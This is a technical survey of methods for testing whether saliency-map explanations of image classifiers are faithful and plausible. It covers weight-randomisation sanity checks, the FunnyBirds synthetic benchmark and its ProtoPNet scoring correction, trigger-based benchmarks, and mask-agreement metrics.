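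Their measure counts saliency outside the target region as leakage, which makes sense if the evidence for a label lies inside the labelled area. But a segmentation network may well use the surrounding grass to decide that a white shape is a sheep, and a faithful map should then highlight some of the grass. A low leakage score could therefore mean that the map matches what people expect rather than what the network used.

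## Does the explanation change when the model changes?

Removal tests change the image and leave the network as it is. A tester can also keep the image, change the network, and check whether the saliency map changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the two standard versions of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, so a saliency map that resembles its output may depend little on the classifier.

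### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. The tester computes a map for the trained network, then randomises the layers in turn from the output layer down, recomputing the map each time, until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages with Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also with small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others trained.

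At each stage they compared the new map with the original using several measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which they calculated once with the signs of the values and once without.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two pictures.
- A correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of local edges.

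For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the real labels, the maps can't be explaining how the images relate to the labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
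| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed almost at once, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the outline remained |
| Guided Backprop | No change | Some change, but the map still highlighted most of the digit |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map, also failed. In one example, they applied Guided Backprop to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights.

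*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found a similar divide for images. Every method that backpropagates gradients without modifying them was sensitive to randomizing the model's weights.

The 2018 results were less clear-cut than "pass" and "fail" suggest. Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, as measured by SSIM. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the rank correlation included the signs of the attributions.

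### How a map can look right without the model

Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain the resemblance to edge detection. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In a uniform area, every position gives the same result, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, the pattern of positive results differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that something similar occurs in networks with many layers.

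Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, which is another reason it keeps the object visible. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradients with two unrelated sets of random numbers and multiplied each by the same image, the two products still looked alike because the image dominated both.

In a typical photograph, the strongest edges belong to the object in the middle, where viewers also expect the evidence to be. A map of edges will therefore often seem plausible, regardless of how the network made its prediction.

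### What a pass or a failure means

If a map is the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't help an engineer find out what the trained network learned. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence about a method than failing them. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a saliency map. Changing any weight would produce completely different noise, so the method would pass both tests with nearly ideal scores. For the skin-cancer classifier that relied on coloured patches, the noise would highlight a patch only by chance.

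*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two checks as necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" needs some qualification, because a faithful map should change when the network's use of the image changes, and randomising some of the weights doesn't always change that use very much.

### Dependence on the task

On some tasks, faithful maps for a trained and a random network may look similar. An image from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains one digit on an empty background, so any network that responds to the image at all will respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the test. ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, since its photographs usually show a single centred object.

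Their remedy is to compare the maps over a range of tasks. If S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

The original test is the special case in which t covers only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew roughly what a correct map should highlight. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also paired small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had only the espresso determine the label.

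On all of these tasks, Guided Backprop's maps for the trained network differed visibly from its maps for a random one. On the tasks with two objects, the trained network's maps also highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the weight test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but suspect that the test is too weak to separate the methods in use. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise treats a failure as specific to one combination of method, network and task.

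This is a good objection to banning Guided Backprop altogether, though it rests mainly on looking at example maps. It doesn't much help the engineer with the bone X-rays. If a method gives the same map for a trained and a random network on those X-rays, its success with espressos and baboons is little reason to trust it there. It seems sensible to run the test on the task in question, and preferably to compare two trained networks that rely on different evidence.

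### Noise and surviving structure

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from conflicting results for Guided Backprop. It does badly in tests that randomise the model's weights. But when they replaced the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies, it clearly outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

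Part of the explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. For windows A and B taken from the same place in two maps, one factor of SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two windows, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which counts as an ideal result. In the 2018 paper's calibration figures, the average SSIM between gradient maps and random noise is 0.00027. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so a gradient map may score well partly because it is noisy.

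The other part is that layer-by-layer randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised.

Large values in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence when the weights above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a group of weak signals then contributes more than a group of strong ones. For two equal-sized groups that differ in strength by a factor of ten, the formula gives about 3%. In residual networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around each block of layers. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly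 correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues don't dispute that explanations should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also acknowledge that their comparison relies on a removal test with its own faults. The comparison still shows that a larger change in the map isn't necessarily a better result.

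### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before making the comparison. It also randomises the network from the input upwards. Averaging mostly hurt gradient-based methods, as Binder's argument predicts, but the overall effect was modest. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The seeded noise map would still pass this version, since averages of unrelated noise are also unrelated.

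The second revision, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, instead of comparing the maps directly. For each network, trained and randomised, the tester sorts the map's values into bins and calculates the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The score is the relative increase in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

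For example, suppose 90% of a map's values fall in one bin and 10% in another, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13. The seeded noise map would score about zero, because it is as disordered before randomisation as after. A weakness is that the entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If a highlight moved from the lesion to the patch without changing in size or strength, the score would be zero, although the explanation would be completely different.

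Hedström and colleagues applied the new test to ten methods and a random map. Guided Backprop now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every task. The random map scored lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM scored slightly below it in some settings. The explanations from all ten methods changed at least somewhat, so they all passed by the yes-or-no standard.

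The researchers also scored each test's reliability by whether its results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. One of the two revisions scored highest in all 16 settings, but often by small margins, and the best score was 0.740 out of 1.

More recent papers only partly account for these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's findings but still reports rank correlation, which noise also pushes towards zero. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 to test a variant of LRP. The maps hardly changed when measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) or HOG (about 0.99), but SSIM fell to roughly 0.5, so whether the maps appear to change depends on which measure is reported.

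### Vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks, but since 2025 researchers have also run the weight test on vision transformers, often to support a new model with built-in explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a transformer called HiT layer by layer and found little similarity between the old and new maps. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result doesn't support that claim, because the seeded noise map would also have produced low similarity.

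*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports an even clearer pass for a transformer that builds its class scores from the contributions of image parts and pairs of parts. Randomising only the class prototypes reduced accuracy on bird species from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between old and new contributions fell from 1 to 0. But these contributions add up almost exactly to the class score, so they could hardly have stayed the same when the scores changed so much. The result is a useful check that the software works, but it provides little evidence about whether each part's contribution depends only on the pixels in that part.

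In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied eleven networks, including two vision transformers. Pretraining made the explanations more dependent on the learned weights but didn't consistently bring them closer to the regions people had marked.

The choice of similarity measure matters for transformers too. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised a small transformer for medical images that produces its own map of evidence for each patch. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their rank correlation was negative and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what would be expected by chance.

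Cosine similarity is misleading here because the map's values are all positive and fairly even. With two patches, for example, maps of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite orders. Gradient Attention Rollout, which had the best deletion and insertion scores of the practical methods in the study, also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 after randomisation. Angelakis therefore treats those scores with caution. The high cosine similarity alone is weak grounds for doubting the method, since its rank correlation and patch overlap also fell, and the randomisation check used only four images per dataset.

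## Can a dataset be built in which the right explanation is known?

Removal and randomisation tests start from an ordinary trained network, so the tester has to infer what a faithful explanation would look like. Researchers can reduce this guesswork by making the images themselves. If they choose what each image contains and which features indicate the label, they know what evidence was available to the network and can check whether an explanation points to it.

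However, a network may not use all the available evidence. Suppose a researcher pastes a blue square into every image of a benign lesion, trains a classifier, and treats the square as the correct explanation for "benign". If the classifier has learned to recognise the lesions and ignores the square, a faithful map will get a poor score, and the benchmark will be measuring plausibility rather than faithfulness.

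A planted cue is a valid reference only if someone has shown that the model uses it. Researchers have shown this by making the cue the only evidence for the label, by removing the cue and measuring the effect, and by designing the network so that only the cue can affect the output.

### The FunnyBirds dataset

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts. They designed a plain body and 4 beaks, 3 types of eyes, 4 types of feet, 9 tails and 6 types of wings to attach to it. They drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to serve as species. All birds of a species have the same five parts, but viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

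The software can redraw any bird without its beak, leaving no black square or blurred area. A beakless bird might still confuse a network that had never seen one, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training images. According to *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), 41% of the training images lack at least one part.

An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the training labels account for this. If two species differ only in their tails, a tailless bird of either species gets both labels with equal probability. The network therefore learns how to classify birds with missing parts. The missing parts are chosen at random, so they don't reveal the species, whereas the holes in ROAR can.

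The researchers also confirmed that a bird with all five parts removed can't be classified more accurately than by guessing, so the body and background contain no information about the species. A network with high accuracy must therefore be using some of the parts, and removing them one at a time shows how much each one matters.

### From maps and boxes to part importance

To compare saliency maps with ProtoPNet's boxes, Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into an importance score for each of the five parts. For a saliency map, the beak's score is the total saliency inside its outline, which they widen slightly to include the edges. For ProtoPNet, they multiply each prototype's similarity by its class weight and assign the result to every pixel in its activation box. They then add up the boxes and sum the values inside each part.

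Some tests need only a list of important parts. A part is listed if it contains more than t% of the map's total saliency or, for ProtoPNet, if the boxes cover at least t% of the part's pixels. The researchers set t automatically, at the value that best balances listing too few parts against listing too many.

These conversions affect the results. Wings cover many more pixels than eyes, so adding up saliency tends to favour large parts. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that not adjusting for size may lower correctness scores. Hesse and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

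### The six tests

FunnyBirds measures three of the Co-12 properties. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Property | Test | What the tester does | What earns a high score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Controlled synthetic data check | Finds the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species | The explanation lists all the parts in one of these sets |
| Completeness | Preservation check | Removes every part that the explanation doesn't list | The prediction stays the same |
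| Completeness | Deletion check | Removes every part that the explanation lists | The prediction changes |
| Completeness | Distractibility | Removes each part and background object in turn, and counts it as unimportant if the class score falls by less than 5% | The explanation lists no unimportant items |
| Correctness | Single deletion | Removes each part in turn and records how far the class score falls | The explanation ranks the parts in the same order as the measured drops |
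| Contrastivity | Target sensitivity | Explains the image for two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird | Each explanation gives its own species' pair more importance than the other explanation does |

The completeness score averages the first three tests and then averages the result with distractibility. Without distractibility, an explanation could score well by listing everything.

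Of the six checks, only the controlled synthetic data check relies on planted evidence without testing what the model used. Suppose that a species can be identified from its tail and wings together, or from its beak and feet together. If the network relies on the tail and wings, an explanation that lists the beak and feet still gets a full score. The deletion check would probably catch this mistake, because the network would still have the tail and wings after the beak and feet were removed.

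An explanation method can also easily score well on completeness without looking at the model. A program that lists all five parts for every bird would do very well on the first three tests, and would lose points on distractibility only when the network ignores a part. But it would fail on contrastivity because it gives the same answer for every species, and it couldn't be scored for correctness because it doesn't rank the parts. The correctness and contrastivity scores are therefore better evidence of faithfulness.

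### A worked correctness score

Suppose an explanation assigns importance to the five parts as follows, and the tester then removes each part and records the drop in the class score.

| Part | Claimed importance | Claimed rank | Measured drop | Measured rank | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beak | 40 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wings | 30 | 2 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 15 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
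| Feet | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For n parts, the Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

FunnyBirds rescales this to (1 + ρ)/2, which gives 0.8 here, and averages it over the test images. A correctness score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation, and a score below 0.5 means the explanation tends to rank the parts backwards.

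The measure uses only the order of the parts, so it can penalize a good explanation. If a network relies entirely on the tail, removing any of the other four parts changes the network's score only slightly, and the order of those four is noise. An explanation that gives the tail nearly all the importance and ranks the rest in random order has an expected correlation of 0.5. Its expected score on the measure is therefore 0.75 out of 1, even though it has found the only part that matters.

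### Results for 24 combinations of model and method

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. They ran general-purpose methods on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and also tested four networks that have built-in explanations or were modified to be easier to explain. The table shows a selection of the results. The overall score is the mean of the scores for the three properties.

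| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer, Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
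| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, as first published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet scored highest. It applies a linear classifier to small patches of the image, here 33 × 33 pixels, and its explanation shows what each patch contributed. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because it processes different parts of the image more independently. Single deletion also treats the parts as independent, so the test suits BagNet particularly well.

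Correctness was weak throughout. The best score was 0.79, for RISE on the vision transformer, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 was excellent on contrastivity but barely better than chance on correctness. The researchers suggest that the methods may find the important areas without ranking them reliably, or that a single number per area may be too simple a description of the network. Rank correlation is also a harsh measure, which may have lowered the scores, especially if the networks rely heavily on one or two parts.

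The scores depended as much on the network as on the explanation method. Grad-CAM's mean score was 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the vision transformer, although all three networks classified at least 98% of the birds correctly. Small differences between methods mean little, because retraining the same network changed the mean score by up to 0.039 in the cases the researchers checked.

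Some of the published scores are misleading without their notes. LIME has a mean of about 0.3, despite completeness between 0.86 and 0.91, because its maps only mark regions as important or unimportant. It can't rank parts, so it gets zero for both correctness and contrastivity. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, also gets zero for contrastivity because it can't explain one class at a time.

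### The correction to ProtoPNet's scores

ProtoPNet appeared to perform very poorly in the 2023 results. Its correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations seemed to rank the parts in roughly the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues attributed this partly to poor localisation, and supported this with a separate check of whether its matched patches show the same bird part.

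However, the correctness score was wrong. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński found an error in the published code (*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, 2024). Fixing it raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. For each measure, the old and new scores sum to about 1, as they would if a ranking had been reversed.

Opłatek and colleagues also objected to activation boxes, because a box may cover most of the bird even if the similarity map has a clear peak on one part. They replaced the boxes with the sum of the similarity maps, each multiplied by its class weight.

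| ProtoPNet explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes, original code | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Boxes, corrected code | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Similarity maps, corrected code | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

With similarity maps, ProtoPNet scores higher on correctness than any of the 24 combinations tested in 2023. It still scores poorly on contrastivity, where random importance scores would get about 0.5. So the claim that ProtoPNet does badly on correctness no longer holds, but the claim that it does badly on contrastivity still does.

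Opłatek and colleagues recommend similarity maps for comparisons with saliency methods, which seems fair because both then have the same format. But for a user who sees only the box, the lower scores are the relevant ones, because they measure how faithful the box is.

### Newer prototype and case-based models

Several later papers use FunnyBirds to support new models. SIC, a 2025 model by Wolf and colleagues, compares a whole image with stored training images and shows which pixels contributed to the similarity. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoFM, which adds a small prototype layer to a large pretrained network without changing that network. The paper also tests three earlier prototype networks, PIP-Net, ST-ProtoPNet and ProtoViT.

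| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIC | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The means in this table use the original formula, which gives ProtoFM 0.88 and BagNet 0.90. Turbé and colleagues report a mean of 0.92 for ProtoFM and write that it beats all 24 of the 2023 combinations, but their mean also includes classification accuracy and insensitivity to the background, on which nearly every model scores close to 1. With those two scores included, BagNet gets 0.94, still higher than ProtoFM.

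PIP-Net's contrastivity score of zero is odd, because even random scores would get about 0.5. Turbé and colleagues take it as a sign that the prototypes often miss the features that distinguish the species. It could also result from ties, because the test counts only cases in which one importance is strictly greater than the other. An explanation that assigns no importance to either of the two alternative species would therefore score zero.

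Some of these papers compare their models with the uncorrected ProtoPNet. Wolf and colleagues report that SIC beats ProtoPNet and the B-cos network on eight of nine measures, but SIC's correctness of 0.72 is below ProtoPNet's corrected 0.75. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 0.73 for its model, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. After the correction, ProtoPNet scores 0.69 with boxes, which reduces ProtoQuant's lead to 0.04, and 0.74 with similarity maps, which puts ProtoPNet slightly ahead.

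Correctness remains the weak point for saliency methods too. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on the FunnyBirds ResNet-50. The paper's own method, which builds its maps from concepts such as "yellow beak", came first with a correctness of 0.64. The researchers gave it an advantage in this test by supplying the five bird parts as its concepts.

### Questions, pasted objects, grids and backdoors

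*CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) controls the evidence by using rendered scenes of simple shapes, with questions such as what colour the small sphere is. The reference mask covers the object the question asks about, and the score is the share of the saliency that falls inside it. Layer-wise relevance propagation was among the best of the ten methods compared. A network that reliably answers correctly must use the sphere, since nothing else in the scene reveals its colour. But it may also need to use the other objects to identify the small sphere, and a faithful map could reasonably highlight them.

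*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, which compares how much the same object matters to two networks. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bamboo forests, then used the same images to train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The dog should matter more to the object network, so a good method should give it more saliency for that network. This difference is much easier to establish than exactly how much either network uses the dog. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight objects that mattered little to the prediction.

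Grid tests use ordinary photographs. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and produced a saliency map for one class at a time. The score is the share of positive saliency that falls in the matching cell, so a uniform map would score 1/9 on a 3 × 3 grid. The weakness is that the network takes the whole grid as input. Grass in a neighbouring photograph may count as evidence for "sheep", and a faithful map would then have to highlight the wrong cell.

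Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) closed this gap in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. In the strictest version of their test, the network processes each cell separately, and the score for a class depends on one cell alone. Any saliency in the other cells is then certainly wrong. Plain gradients pass automatically, because the gradient is exactly zero for any pixel that has no influence on the score. Grad-CAM can fail, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and applies the same weights everywhere. The test doesn't measure whether the map is right within the cell, and a network wired this way has no other practical use. Rao and colleagues also found that applying different methods at different layers skews comparisons between them.

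*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackX, a benchmark that borrows a technique from attacks on neural networks. The researchers add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and change the labels of those images to a chosen class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the trigger is present. If pasting the trigger into a new image changes the prediction from "dog" to the chosen class, the trigger must have caused the change, and a faithful map should highlight the trigger.

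This is the same reasoning as in the skin-cancer study, where pasting in coloured patches changed the diagnosis, except that here the researchers plant the shortcut themselves. It gives strong evidence that the model uses the planted pattern, but not that it uses every pixel of it. A network might respond to only one corner of the pattern, and a map of that corner would then be more faithful than a map of the whole. Yang and colleagues also found that comparisons depend on how researchers process the maps and which output they explain, so they recommend a fixed procedure.

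### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Hesse and colleagues concede that their birds don't reflect all the difficulties of real images. They argue that the dataset is still useful as long as explanation methods perform poorly on it, and recommend using it alongside benchmarks on photographs. They also tried more realistic versions, with photographic backgrounds and textured parts, and found that the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions.

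The backgrounds in FunnyBirds never help to identify the species, so networks can't improve their accuracy by using them. Backgrounds in real photographs often do help, and faithful and plausible explanations are most likely to differ on such images. A method that tends to highlight the main object, regardless of what the network used, would therefore appear more faithful on FunnyBirds than on the skin-lesion images with coloured patches.

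The tables in *ConEx* allow a rough check, because Elisha and colleagues tested the same six methods on photographs with deletion and insertion. For ResNet-50, deletion and insertion rank the methods in the same order on both bird photographs and ImageNet, and FunnyBirds' contrastivity scores give that order too. FunnyBirds' correctness scores agree on the best method and the worst two but order the middle three differently, which gives a rank correlation of 0.83. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only six methods from one study, and deletion and insertion have problems of their own.

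Some of the FunnyBirds findings also match the 2024 ImageNet benchmark by the same researchers, in which maps that keep the sign of their values and networks with built-in explanations did better. In FunnyBirds, taking absolute values lowered the mean score of Integrated Gradients on all three standard networks, for example from 0.81 to 0.75 on ResNet-50.

A specialised field may need its own synthetic images. *FunnyNodules* (2025) introduces a customisable medical dataset for testing correctness and contrastivity, and reports trials on both standard and prototype-based models. These trials only demonstrate how the dataset works, because the researchers didn't tune the models enough to compare them.

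The choice of network may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of images. On the same birds, RISE scored well above Input×Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, when the network was VGG16 (0.78 against 0.69), but slightly below it when the network was ResNet-50 (0.62 against 0.64). Anyone who uses FunnyBirds to choose a method for photographs should therefore at least check the scores for the architecture they plan to use.

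## How is agreement with human expectations measured?

Researchers test plausibility by scoring how closely an explanation agrees with a human reference, a record of what people consider evidence for the label.

### Masks, gaze and ratings

The most common reference for human expectations is a mask, an outline or box that someone has drawn around the object or lesion. The same masks work for every network and saliency method, and many datasets already include them for other purposes. But an outline of a dog shows where the dog is, not which parts of it a person needs to recognise it. It treats the ear and the middle of the flank as equally good evidence, and it excludes the lead and the kennel, although people also use such context.

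Records of where people look or click are closer to how people do the task. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, compared two kinds of saliency map with eye-tracking data from five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one metric, the maps scored about as well as a baseline that compares the radiologists with each other. However, radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, and eye-tracking data doesn't distinguish these from areas they find suspicious. Gaze data also covers the whole reading of an image rather than one diagnosis. Clicks are more deliberate, since people choose the parts they think matter, but they leave out whatever people use without noticing.

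The third option is to show people the explanation and ask them to rate it. This works for any format, including prototype explanations, where a mask can't be used to check whether two patches look alike. However, the ratings depend on how the question is worded, how the overlay looks and who the raters are.

Control maps can show how much of a rating is due to the overlay itself. For *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated how useful 160 maps were for spotting a collapsed lung. Grad-CAM produced 70 of the maps, an attention-based method produced 70, ten were random noise, and ten came from the correct outlines. The noise ratings indicate how highly people rate any coloured overlay, and the outline ratings indicate how highly a map could be rated if it matched the correct outline.

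### Four scores for agreement with a mask

Suppose a tester divides an image into 100 cells, and the object covers 20 of them. A saliency map puts 60% of its total saliency inside the object, and 8 of its 10 most salient cells are inside. The table gives this map's scores, with approximate scores for a random map.

| Score | Definition | Example map | Random map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing game, or hit rate | 1 if the most salient cell is inside the mask and 0 if not, averaged over many images | 1 or 0 | 0.20 |
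| Share of saliency inside the mask | Saliency inside the mask divided by total saliency | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU) | Cells in both the mask and the highlighted area, divided by cells in either | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random cell inside the mask has more saliency than a random cell outside it | 0.69 | 0.50 |

To measure overlap, the tester must first decide which cells count as highlighted. If the top 10 do, they share 8 cells with the 20-cell mask. Together the highlighted area and the mask cover 10 + 20 − 8 = 22 cells, so the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36.

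AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the whole ranking, so it needs no cut-off. Pairing each of the 20 cells inside the object with each of the 80 outside it gives 1,600 pairs. If the order is random within the top 10 and within the other 90, the inside cell should rank higher in about 1,100 of these pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.69.

Each score has a weakness. The pointing game depends only on the peak, so a map with one bright cell on the object and the rest of its saliency on the background gets full marks. Overlap depends heavily on the cut-off. If only 10 cells are highlighted and the object covers 20, even a map that puts all 10 on the object scores just 10/20, or 0.50. AUROC depends only on how the cells rank by saliency, not on how much each one has.

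Most of these scores also depend on object size. If a dog fills 80% of a photograph, a map that highlights the entire image has an overlap of 0.80. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame would also score well on many photographs, because photographers tend to centre their subject. These simple baselines are therefore as useful here as a random ranking is in a deletion test.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for size by dividing the share of saliency inside a region by the share of the image that the region covers:

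E = (saliency inside the region / total saliency) / (area of the region / area of the image)

They call this ratio enrichment. The example map has an enrichment of 0.60/0.20 = 3, and a uniform map always has an enrichment of 1. The correction matters in their study because hospitals frame the chest differently, so a network that behaves the same way at each could still produce different raw shares.

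### Saliency-Bench

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight image datasets with reference masks. Five use human annotations and cover the gender of a person in a photograph, natural and urban scenes, lung nodules, pancreatic tumours, and prohibited items in security X-rays. The other three cover pets, actions and everyday objects, and use the outline of the foreground in place of a human explanation.

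Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on each dataset and tested six saliency methods on the trained networks. They measured plausibility, which they call alignment, with overlap and the pointing game. They used the insertion test to measure faithfulness. The table gives the two plausibility scores for ResNet-18 on natural and urban scenes.

| Method | Overlap | Pointing game |
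| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.543 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.536 | 0.281 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.457 | 0.301 |
| Occlusion | 0.381 | 0.460 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.366 | 0.478 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.363 | 0.422 |

Overlap and the pointing game rank the methods in roughly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.66. Integrated Gradients ranks second on overlap but last on the pointing game, while Grad-CAM ranks fifth on overlap but first on the pointing game. A claim that one method is "more plausible" than another therefore means little unless it specifies the score.

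Differences between datasets were larger still. Grad-CAM's overlap on ResNet-18 ranged from 0.06 for pancreatic tumours to 0.50 for everyday objects. Mask size may explain much of this range, since a tumour covers a small part of a scan.

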